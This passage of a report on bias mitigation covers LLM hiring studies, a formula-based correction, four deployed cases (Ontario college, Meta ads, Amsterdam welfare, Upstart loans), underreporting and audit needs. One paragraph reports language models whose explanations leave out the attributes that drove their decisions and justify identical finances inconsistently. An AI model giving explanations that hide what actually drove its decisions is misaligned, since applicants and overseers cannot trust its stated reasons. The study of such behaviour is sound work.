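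The edit has an advantage over a prompt as documentation, because its formula specifies exactly what it changes inside the model. But the formula does not show how the edit affects applicants, so an employer would still have to count the changed decisions. The employer would also need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services such as GPT-4o do not have.

### What later hiring studies found

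Three studies from 2026 tested parts of these findings on other models or in other countries.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumé data, all of which reasoned before they answered. Their program has a language model suggest attributes that might matter, adds or removes each one in the applications, and checks whether the decisions change. It reports a bias as unmentioned if the model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changes. Five of the seven models had an unmentioned gender bias and five had an unmentioned racial bias, again in favour of women and of people with Black-sounding names. The gaps were smaller, at about 3 to 5 points, partly because the models reasoned first.

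The program also found biases that nobody had specified in advance. In loan decisions, three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than people from the majority religion, but its explanations mentioned religion in only 12% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanations described the applicant's debts as insurmountable in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second.

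But models do sometimes mention race in their written reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, and GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%, so Karvonen and Marks' count of zero does not hold for every model. Mentions are also hard to interpret. In loan cases, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, but the background may still have affected its answer.

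Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on Japanese-style résumés. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models rated candidates with women's names 0.16 points higher than identical candidates with men's names. Telling the models to ignore name and gender did not significantly change this gap. A small benefit remains possible, because the data are compatible with anything from a 0.07-point reduction to a slight increase, and the team tried only one wording of the instruction.

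Removing the names eliminated nearly the whole effect. This was inevitable, because the name was the only difference between the paired résumés. Removing the names also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the nameless résumés.

Real résumés contain other clues, such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés from Singapore that included these details but no names. The models asked to guess a candidate's ethnicity and gender were nearly always right. In hiring decisions, the models tended to favour candidates who seemed from their interests and languages to be Chinese or Caucasian men, and to rank those who seemed to be Malay or Indian women lowest. An employer therefore can't assume that bias will run in the direction the American résumés suggested.

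Tan and colleagues also asked the models to explain each decision in two or three sentences before giving it. When the models compared two candidates directly, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the overall change could be due to chance. Asking for reasons did not reliably reduce bias, though the reasons might reassure the people who read them.

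### Writing the correction as a formula

The difficulty of comparing two explanations disappears if the developer builds the mitigation as a separate correction. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, propose this for lenders, who in the United States must tell refused applicants which factors counted against them. Their method keeps the original model and subtracts a weighted sum of simple terms from its score:

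mitigated score = original score − (θ₁ × term 1 + θ₂ × term 2 + …)

The method sets the weights θ to narrow the gap between groups while keeping the predictions accurate. None of the terms uses the protected attribute.

Suppose the correction subtracts 0.10 from the scores of applicants with a long-held address and adds 0.04 for a steady job. An applicant with both goes from 0.62 to 0.56, and readers can see why without an attribution method. Rudin's objection does not apply to the correction, because the formula is the change itself, not an approximation of it.

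Many attribution methods also have the property that the attributions for a difference between two scores equal the difference between their attributions. With such a method, a lender can calculate the mitigated score's attributions by subtracting the correction's attributions from the original score's. If the original model gives an applicant 0.15 for a long-held address and the correction takes away 0.10, the mitigated model gives 0.05.

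The correction's readability depends on its terms. Franks and Miroshnikov also build corrections from parts of the original model's decision trees, and a long sum of those would be much harder to follow than two yes-or-no items. As with COMMOD, the original score still comes from a black box, so a refused applicant must still be given a post-hoc explanation for that part.

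## What was found when deployed mitigation was examined?

Most tests of bias mitigation use public datasets and don't affect real decisions, such as who gets a loan. Outsiders have rarely examined mitigation in systems that institutions run or buy. Four cases come close to this, in college advising, housing advertisements, welfare and consumer credit. In the college advising case, the researchers had real student records but had to build a stand-in for the vendor's model.

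### A college's early warning system

Colleges use early warning systems to predict which new students will not finish their programmes, and advisers then contact the flagged students. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a public college in Ontario that makes its predictions on a vendor's platform. Staff see little of how the platform processes the data and cannot change the algorithms it selects.

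A college in this position can still adjust the model's scores, so the researchers tested six post-processing methods. They could not run these on the vendor's live model, so they trained a boosted-tree model on the college's own records and treated it as a black box. The data covered 168,550 first-semester students, 42,138 of whom formed the test set. They excluded a seventh method because it handles only two groups at a time and would have needed months of computation.

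The team ran each method separately for age, gender and residency (domestic or international), and counted how many of the 42,138 predictions it changed.

| Method | Age | Gender | Residency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adjusted threshold for everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
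| Individual and group debiasing | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group thresholds that flag about half of each group | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

Individual and group debiasing estimates how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then corrects predictions in the disadvantaged group that seem to depend on group membership. It made no corrections for gender. For residency, it changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of them predicted to succeed from 91.6% to 95.6%. The share for domestic students stayed at 75.6%, so the method widened the gap it was supposed to close. The team's code had treated the smallest group, international students, as the disadvantaged one.

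A prediction of success also means that no adviser contacts the student. The published rates imply that roughly four in five of the 706 students did not finish.

The reject option method used the same rule and had the same error. When the researchers set it to favour domestic students instead, the gap narrowed from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the system missed more of the domestic students who would not finish (49.9% instead of 43.8%). The debiasing method changed no predictions after the same correction.

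Modification with bias scores, which reverses the predictions it rates as most biased, looks like a success on paper:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students who finished and had no flag | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Students who did not finish and had no flag | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The gap between women and men fell from 3.5 points to 0.3 in the first row and from 15.5 to 10.3 in the second, so the predictions moved closer to equalized odds. The method achieved this by flagging far fewer people. Based on the published rates, about 3,400 of its 4,842 changes removed the flag from a student who did not finish. McConvey and colleagues call this pattern "fairness theatre": the figures on an institution's dashboard improve while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

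The last method in the table brought the groups' rates closest together, but it flagged about half of all students. The original model flagged 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group, which is about as many as advisers can handle.

These results are evidence about the methods, not about the vendor's system or anything the college has done. The researchers could not check whether their model's predictions match those of the live system. They also wrote their own versions of all six methods, and the rule about group size applies to those versions. The college records a transfer to another institution as a failure, which affects every error rate above.

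### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but algorithms run by Meta, Facebook's owner, decide who in that audience sees the ad. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that these algorithms discriminated in the delivery of housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the settlement required Meta to pay a $115,054 penalty and build a mitigation method, the Variance Reduction System.

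Ads compete in an automatic auction for each opportunity to appear on someone's screen. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality

While a housing ad runs, the system compares each group's share of the ad's views with a target share. The target is the group's share of all ad views in the past 30 days among people who were eligible to see this ad. The system then raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the two shares closer. The settlement measures the remaining difference as follows:

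variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |target share − actual share|

If men and women should each get half of an ad's views but women get 60%, the variance is 10%. Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race at or below 10% for 81% of them. Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and zip codes.

Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks compliance. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse the number of views by group for each housing ad, which it uses to recalculate the variances. For the first period, Guidehouse had no disaggregated data and created synthetic data to supplement its analysis. It has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs.

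Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, used only the tools that any advertiser has. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns on Meta's bias mitigation system. The ads were for products such as golf and hair care, because Meta can reject real housing ads that lack the label. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's location indicated their race.

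The system made delivery more even. In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10% without it and below 10% with it. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was below 5% in 15 of 18 ads even without the system. But the researchers did not know Meta's target shares, so they estimated them by averaging the shares in the ads that ran with the system on. This meant those ads were bound to look close to the target. The test shows that the system gives different ads a more similar mix of viewers, but it is weaker evidence that this is the mix the settlement requires.

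The paired ads also showed a drawback that the compliance reports could not. On the same budget, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people when the system was on, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. For the hair product, which normally goes mostly to Black women, both groups compared saw the ad less often in four of six pairs. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, because the group that had been underserved also lost views. The two ads in a pair had different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference in any one pair.

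Imana and colleagues found further gaps in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives large and small ads equal weight. It allows Meta to miss the race target for 19% of its ads, and in a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the views. Meta could therefore comply while leaving most views unadjusted. The researchers have no evidence that it does so, and housing ads may differ from political ones.

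Meta also voluntarily applies the system to employment and credit ads, where it has no binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% when the system was not applied. This comparison involved one ad and three audiences, but an advertiser or regulator could easily repeat it.

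Finally, the team tried a simpler mitigation, splitting the $20 equally between four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so more even delivery does not have to reduce reach. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so they could not do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them using its own estimates.

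In a letter to the court, the Justice Department set June 27, 2026 as the settlement's end date. The tests therefore cover a period when Meta was still legally required to meet the targets.

### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Smart Check, a model built by the city of Amsterdam, scored welfare applications and flagged those scoring above 0.56 for investigation. A flag did not mean refusal, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model that people can read. Its 15 features did not include the applicant's sex or ethnic background.

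Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

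The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The City of Amsterdam used a form of reweighing to mitigate bias. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among cases that had not. On test applications from April 2021 to March 2022, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged before the reweighing, and almost equally likely after it. In its public register of algorithms, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

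The journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documentation through a public records request in 2023. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the journalists knew of no earlier arrangement like this. The totals were counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight ways of grouping applicants, on three datasets, before and after reweighing. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences did not alter the findings.

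From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved the pilot that November and later dropped the project.

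This is partly due to the training data. More than half of the past cases in the data were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will flag too many applicants, which a higher threshold could have corrected.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports compares the reweighted model in the pilot with the original model on the earlier applications, so both the model and the applicants differ. The reweighing may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or chance may have played a part in a three-month pilot. Running both models on the pilot applications would help separate these explanations. Officials could see from the formula how each of the 15 features affected a score, but this did not explain the reversal, which they discovered only by investigating real applicants.

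The counts also showed that reweighing by nationality had a side effect on full-time parents, a group the city had not tried to help. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighing increased the difference.

### Upstart's loan model

The American company Upstart runs a lending platform whose machine learning model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early. Banks and investors use these predictions to approve and price loans. The model considers applicants' education, and in 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that this could disadvantage people of colour. Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

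Upstart made two changes before any testing began. It stopped grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group, minority or not. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The monitor's figures describe the model after both changes, so they do not show what the changes achieved.

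Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, received data and technical information under confidentiality safeguards and published redacted reports. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, which was the monitor's threshold for a closer look. The monitor found no evidence that any single feature was a proxy for race but could not rule out that combinations of features were.

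US law on lending can require a company to replace a model if a less discriminatory alternative would serve its legitimate business needs. The monitor searched for one by trying many combinations of features and training settings. It focused on two candidates, and compared them with the existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 90% |
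| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures were calculated as if the existing model's predictions were exactly right, though the monitor knew they were not. The public report omits how Upstart measures error and how much Model 2 would raise the approval ratio, so readers cannot weigh the model's benefits against its drawbacks.

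The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much extra error is acceptable. The monitor tested the existing model on five parts of the data and calculated the standard error of its average error. This was 10 points, so the monitor treated any alternative within 10 points as comparable. Model 2 passed and Model 4 did not. Upstart compares the two models on each part of the data and checks whether one is consistently better.

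Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The alternative's average error is 5 points higher, which is less than the standard error of the existing model's average (about 7), so it passes the monitor's test. But it fails Upstart's test because it is worse by 5 points on every part.

Upstart's test is better at detecting a real difference. The monitor wanted to know whether the difference is large enough to matter, but the answer it gets depends partly on how many tests it runs. With 15 parts instead of five, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just pass. The monitor considered that margin too narrow because the extra tests would not be fully independent.

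A test on later loans better supports the monitor's view. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from 2014 to 2018, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the monitor had chosen the alternative's features using data that included the later loans.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records that the parties never agreed. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, but maintained that this one would unacceptably reduce accuracy. The monitor warned that a company that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". According to its website, Upstart offered its own alternative, which it claimed could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor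 did not validate that claim.

Lenders never used Model 2, because Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis. After more than three years, the public reports describe in detail how to search for a fairer model, but they include no measurement of how using one affected applicants.

### What each kind of access made visible

| Examiner | Could examine the model | Compared results with and without mitigation | Saw results from live use |
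| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McConvey and colleagues | Only a replica | Yes | No |
| Guidehouse | No | No | Yes, as reported by Meta |
| Imana and colleagues | No | Yes, with paired ads | Yes |
| Lighthouse Reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, as totals from the city |
| Relman Colfax | Yes | Yes, for alternatives | Only for the existing model |

Auditors with more access did not always find more. Imana and colleagues had the least access, yet they discovered the loss of reach because they could switch the mitigation on and off. Guidehouse had official data on every housing ad above a minimum size, but it could only check whether Meta had met targets that did not cover reach or cost.

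Other findings did depend on privileged access. Only the city of Amsterdam knew which applications had turned out to deserve investigation, so no outsider could have found the reversal by submitting test applications. The monitor could look for a better loan model only because it had Upstart's data on past borrowers and could retrain the model.

None of the published results for the three real systems show how many individual decisions mitigation changed. Meta would find this hard to count, because each auction runs only once, with or without the adjusted bid. Amsterdam could easily have counted the applicants whose result changed, because it had both models and was already running the journalists' tests.

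### Why four cases cannot give a failure rate

All four systems had problems, but this does not mean that mitigation usually fails in practice, because each system came under scrutiny for a particular reason. Meta faced a lawsuit and Upstart faced public criticism, so their systems may be worse than average. Amsterdam shared its code readily because officials were confident that their model was fair, and the Ontario college cooperated with researchers, so these two systems may be better than average.

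Many institutions do less to examine their models. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Relman Colfax suspects that many other companies would have refused to share the information that Upstart shared. Journalists and researchers may also be more likely to write about a system that failed than about one that worked.

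The Amsterdam case is enough to disprove the general claim that a gap closed on past applications will stay closed when a city uses the model on new ones. In Amsterdam, the gap reappeared in the opposite direction. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to draw systems at random from a complete list and get the same access to each, including those whose owners would rather not take part.

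## Why do researchers and companies not report more?

Counting changed decisions takes little work, so effort is a poor explanation for leaving the counts out. Researchers and companies probably have different reasons. A bank may fear that publishing the counts would lead to lawsuits, which isn't a concern for a researcher using the Adult dataset. Researchers may omit them because space in a conference paper is limited.

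### Habits in research

Researchers tend to test bias mitigation methods on the same few datasets. Waller and colleagues' 2023 survey of 33 methods found that 32 had results on Adult, 15 on German Credit and 9 on COMPAS. The survey drew on papers that use well-known fairness datasets, which inflates these numbers, but Adult also dominates Hort and colleagues' much larger collection.

It is less clear that using old datasets causes poor reporting, since Krco and colleagues counted changed decisions on Adult without difficulty. Researchers may see no point in reporting these changes because nobody will make loan decisions about the people who answered a census survey in 1994. This is a guess, as the surveys of papers record what is missing but not why.

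Page limits explain little of the underreporting, because Simson and colleagues searched appendices and code too and still found many details missing. A table of changed decisions for two groups would also take up only a few lines.

The convenience of using two groups is a better explanation, because it is built into the methods. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of them require the user to name a single protected attribute in advance. The common fairness measures also compare two groups. A researcher who keeps all six racial groups in COMPAS must compare 15 pairs instead of one and decide how to combine the 15 gaps. The table of changed decisions grows from 16 numbers to 48. Merging the groups into two takes one line of code and avoids this extra work. Convenience explains why groups are missing, but not why papers with only two groups leave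 out the counts.

A fourth possible reason is that reviewers reward papers for improving on a baseline. That baseline can be the original model, which is easy to improve on, and a count of the people the new method made worse off would only give reviewers something to object to. It is less plausible that reviewers mainly reward beating rival methods, because many papers that propose a method don't compare it with any other. Someone could test the effect of reporting the count by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with it and one without, and comparing the scores.

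### What developers do with fairness toolkits

There is more direct evidence about companies, because researchers have interviewed developers and watched them work.

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 companies and surveyed 267 others. Only 21% of the survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave none. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward work on fairness.

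These developers already knew that an average can improve while some users end up worse off. One described changes that improved the team's fairness figures but made the product worse for some users in unexpected ways. In the survey, 71% said tools for understanding such side effects would be very or extremely useful. So, at least in 2018, teams wanted to know what their fixes had changed but lacked a convenient way to find out.

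Toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 have since made mitigation easier, but they also influence how people use it. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked 11 practitioners to build a model that predicts which Portuguese pupils need tutoring. The participants then tried both toolkits for the first time while thinking aloud. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, and five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported that better. Most copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one thought through what the choice of fairness measure or protected attribute would mean.

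Much of the under-reporting may come from developers copying toolkit examples. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that the toolkits' default reports give only the difference between groups, so a developer who copies the example also copies a report that cannot show levelling down. An earlier study with 20 practitioners, *Towards Fairness in Practice* (Richardson and colleagues, 2021), likewise found that toolkits strongly influenced decisions but presented fairness results poorly.

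Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 practitioners, though many skipped questions. Of the 31 who answered a question about procedures, five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure. Of 24 respondents, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and 22 said that demand from stakeholders mattered when they decided whether to test for fairness. One respondent wanted toolkits to produce reports for colleagues, customers and investors. Developers who want a fast solution have little reason to find out what mitigation changed if those people don't ask.

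Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners tasks with medical data, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twelve of them calculated every available measure without asking whether it suited the task, and accepted the model once some figures reached a target, often an arbitrary one. A developer who stops at that point does not learn for whom the decisions changed. This approach was common among beginners (6 of 10) and rarer among the most experienced (2 of 11), so training may help.

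One participant thought it would be a problem for a company to admit publicly to flipping a model's outputs, as some post-processing methods do. This is a single remark, but it fits Holstein and colleagues' experience of recruiting, when many of the people they approached declined for fear of bad press or the loss of trade secrets.

*From Expectation to Habit* (2024) finds that practitioners intend to use a toolkit mainly because they expect it to reduce bias, and partly out of habit. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) warns that people who volunteer for interviews about fairness may care more about it than their colleagues do, and may exaggerate what they do about it. The samples are too small to estimate a rate for the industry, but because both distortions would make practice look better than it is, the true share of organisations with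 a defined process is unlikely to be much higher than five in 31.

### Separate teams and legal risk

US lenders are an exception, because the law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about 50 years and regulators send examiners to check. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending unit, and nearly all said their employer expected tests for discrimination.

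The people who build the models often don't see the results of fairness tests. US law prohibits both disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that hurts one group more than another without a business need. These prohibitions can seem to conflict, because a lender has to know or estimate applicants' race to test for disparate impact, but many lenders fear that using race anywhere in development will count as disparate treatment. They therefore keep the race data, and often the test results, from the modelling team. One engineer said that after a bad result, modellers "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong.

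Another lender lets modellers run an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs. Its lawyers worry that a modeller with 150 runs could adjust the model until the estimator had in effect revealed the race data. Under such rules, a modelling team could not write a before-and-after report even if it wanted to. Some lenders are slowly beginning to let modellers test for disparate impact after they have chosen their best-performing model.

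The same fear could discourage a company from publishing its results. Waller and colleagues give the example of a system that selects six people for job interviews:

| | Men invited | Women invited | Women's rate as a share of men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 50% |
| Mitigated model | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 100% |

The two rows together show that at least one man lost an interview, although the second row looks ideal on its own. If the method used applicants' sex to change the decisions, he may have a legal claim. Waller and colleagues explain that UK law forbids changing an outcome because of a protected attribute, except in narrow cases of "positive action". US law has allowed more, but the permitted cases are disputed. Waller and colleagues consider post-processing the riskiest type of method because it often changes decisions directly based on people's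 group.

A company could therefore reasonably worry that its report would help a plaintiff. Measuring a gap and doing nothing is also risky, since the measurement shows that the company knew about the gap. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty to do so can add legal risk. These interviews are good evidence of what companies fear, but they don't establish how a court would treat such a record.

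Fear of disparate treatment cannot fully explain the lack of reporting either. Most lenders in the study remove one feature at a time, retrain the model, and check whether the gap narrows without much loss of performance. This method avoids the problem because the model never uses race, and a report would not show anyone changing a decision because of it. Even so, Black and colleagues write that remarkably little is known about how lenders apply these requirements in practice.

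Money may also explain some of the underreporting. Fair lending teams only advise, and executives can reject a fairer model that costs too much. Interviewees described modellers who would not accept any measurable loss of performance. One said colleagues argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a performance score that normally lies between 0.5 and 1, was meaningful. A full report would have to include the fairer models the company found and rejected. Upstart's dispute with its monitor became public only because Upstart had agreed to outside monitoring.

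### Missing data and trade secrets

A company can't report effects by group if it doesn't know who belongs to which group. In the 2018 survey, 70% of those asked wanted tools for checking fairness without data on individuals. One team tried to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, found the results unreliable, and gave up.

European data protection law is part of the reason, but companies may overestimate how much it restricts them. Waller and colleagues note that organisations often avoid collecting protected attributes because of misconceptions about whether they may use them for audits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion and health, but not to data on sex or age. The law is therefore a poor reason for a company to have no figures by sex, though it might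 explain a lack of figures by religion.

Signals from regulators strongly influence how US lenders test for bias. Many lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses, a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had described in a white paper. Lenders took the paper as a sign that the method was acceptable. Such signals can also limit what lenders test for. An engineer said that lenders mostly test for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seem satisfied with that.

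Trade secrecy is the weakest of the legal reasons. It can justify withholding a formula, as the maker of COMPAS does, but a company can report how many women the mitigated model accepts and the original model rejects without revealing features or weights. Competitors might learn something from a lender's acceptance rates, though the lender could publish the changes as percentages of each group's applicants without disclosing how many people applied.

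Mitigation also makes a system harder to explain. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) points out that mitigation adds another automated step, and that papers rarely acknowledge this. A company that struggles to explain its original model to a rejected applicant then has to explain the mitigation step as well.

### What the law asks for

Legal duties could overcome this reluctance, but the main ones focus on the finished system.

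| | Figures for the system in use | Figures from before mitigation | Who sees them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, including accuracy for specific groups | Not expressly | Authorities, on request |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates and impact ratios | No | The public |
| US fair lending examinations | Yes, in practice | Often, when the lender looks for a fairer model | Examiners |

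The EU AI Act treats most systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine the data for likely biases and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It also lets providers use specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, so they are less able to use data protection as an excuse for not reporting more.

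Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test reports, the measures used to assess potentially discriminatory effects, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. The provider must also describe relevant changes made over the system's lifetime. A careful provider could use this description to compare the model before and after mitigation, but Annex IV doesn't require the comparison. Waller and colleagues write that the Act makes providers demonstrate the processes they use to ensure non-discrimination, rather than enforcing it directly.

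These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. If that delay takes effect, providers do not have to keep this file yet.

Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring and promotion tools in New York City since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates:

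impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In the interview example, the audit of the mitigated model would show a selection rate of 30% for both sexes and an impact ratio of 1. The reader would not learn that the ratio used to be 0.5, that anyone had applied a mitigation method, or that men had lost places. Comparing two years' audits would not show what the mitigation did either, because the applicants change as well as the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

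For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, so the duty to publish has little effect.

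Fair lending examinations come closest to producing a before-and-after record, although Black and colleagues found no official guidance on exactly how to test. A lawyer at one lender said regulators expect the lender to look for less discriminatory alternatives and document the search. Such a search compares the original model with possible replacements on performance and the gap between groups. These records are for examiners, so borrowers and researchers don't see them. The documents also don't have to list the applicants who would have received a different decision.

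Interviewees said these examinations motivated them more than the risk of lawsuits did. The same lawyer said the lender would not even review its models without the legal risk. By contrast, someone who worked with insurers, which don't face the same kind of supervision, saw no regular testing there.

That motive may now be weakening. After the interviews, the CFPB finalised a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, so lenders could still lose a lawsuit. But if examiners stop asking about disparate impact, lenders will have less reason to search for fairer models and to keep records of what they find.

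## What does an auditor need in order to check a mitigation method?

An auditor of a bias mitigation method has to find out which people received different decisions, whether the method caused the changes, and whether the effect lasts. The task is the same for bank examiners, journalists and a company's own staff.

| Step | Access it needs | What stays unknown without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the fairness measure, groups and test data in advance | The system's purpose, the data columns, and records of earlier tests and rejected versions | Whether the developer chose the measure or the model because it looked good |
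| Run the original and mitigated models on the same people | Both models' outputs | What mitigation changed |
| Count the changes by group and direction | Protected attributes and true outcomes | Who gained, who lost, and whether the new decisions are right more often |
| Repeat the training | Training data, code and settings | Whether mitigation or plain retraining caused the changes |
| Test subgroups | Further attributes and many more people; model weights also help | Whether a subgroup lost while the average improved |
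| Measure again after deployment | Live applications, decisions and later outcomes | Whether the gap stayed closed |

The plan should be dated and state how large a change would matter. The records of rejected versions show how much choice the developer had. If a developer trains 40 mitigated models and submits the one with the smallest gap, that gap will probably be smaller on the developer's test data than on data from new people.

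An auditor cannot compare the model before and after mitigation if the developer has deleted the original. Developers should therefore keep a working copy of the original, or at least its decisions on a fixed set of people.

### How much access is enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests.

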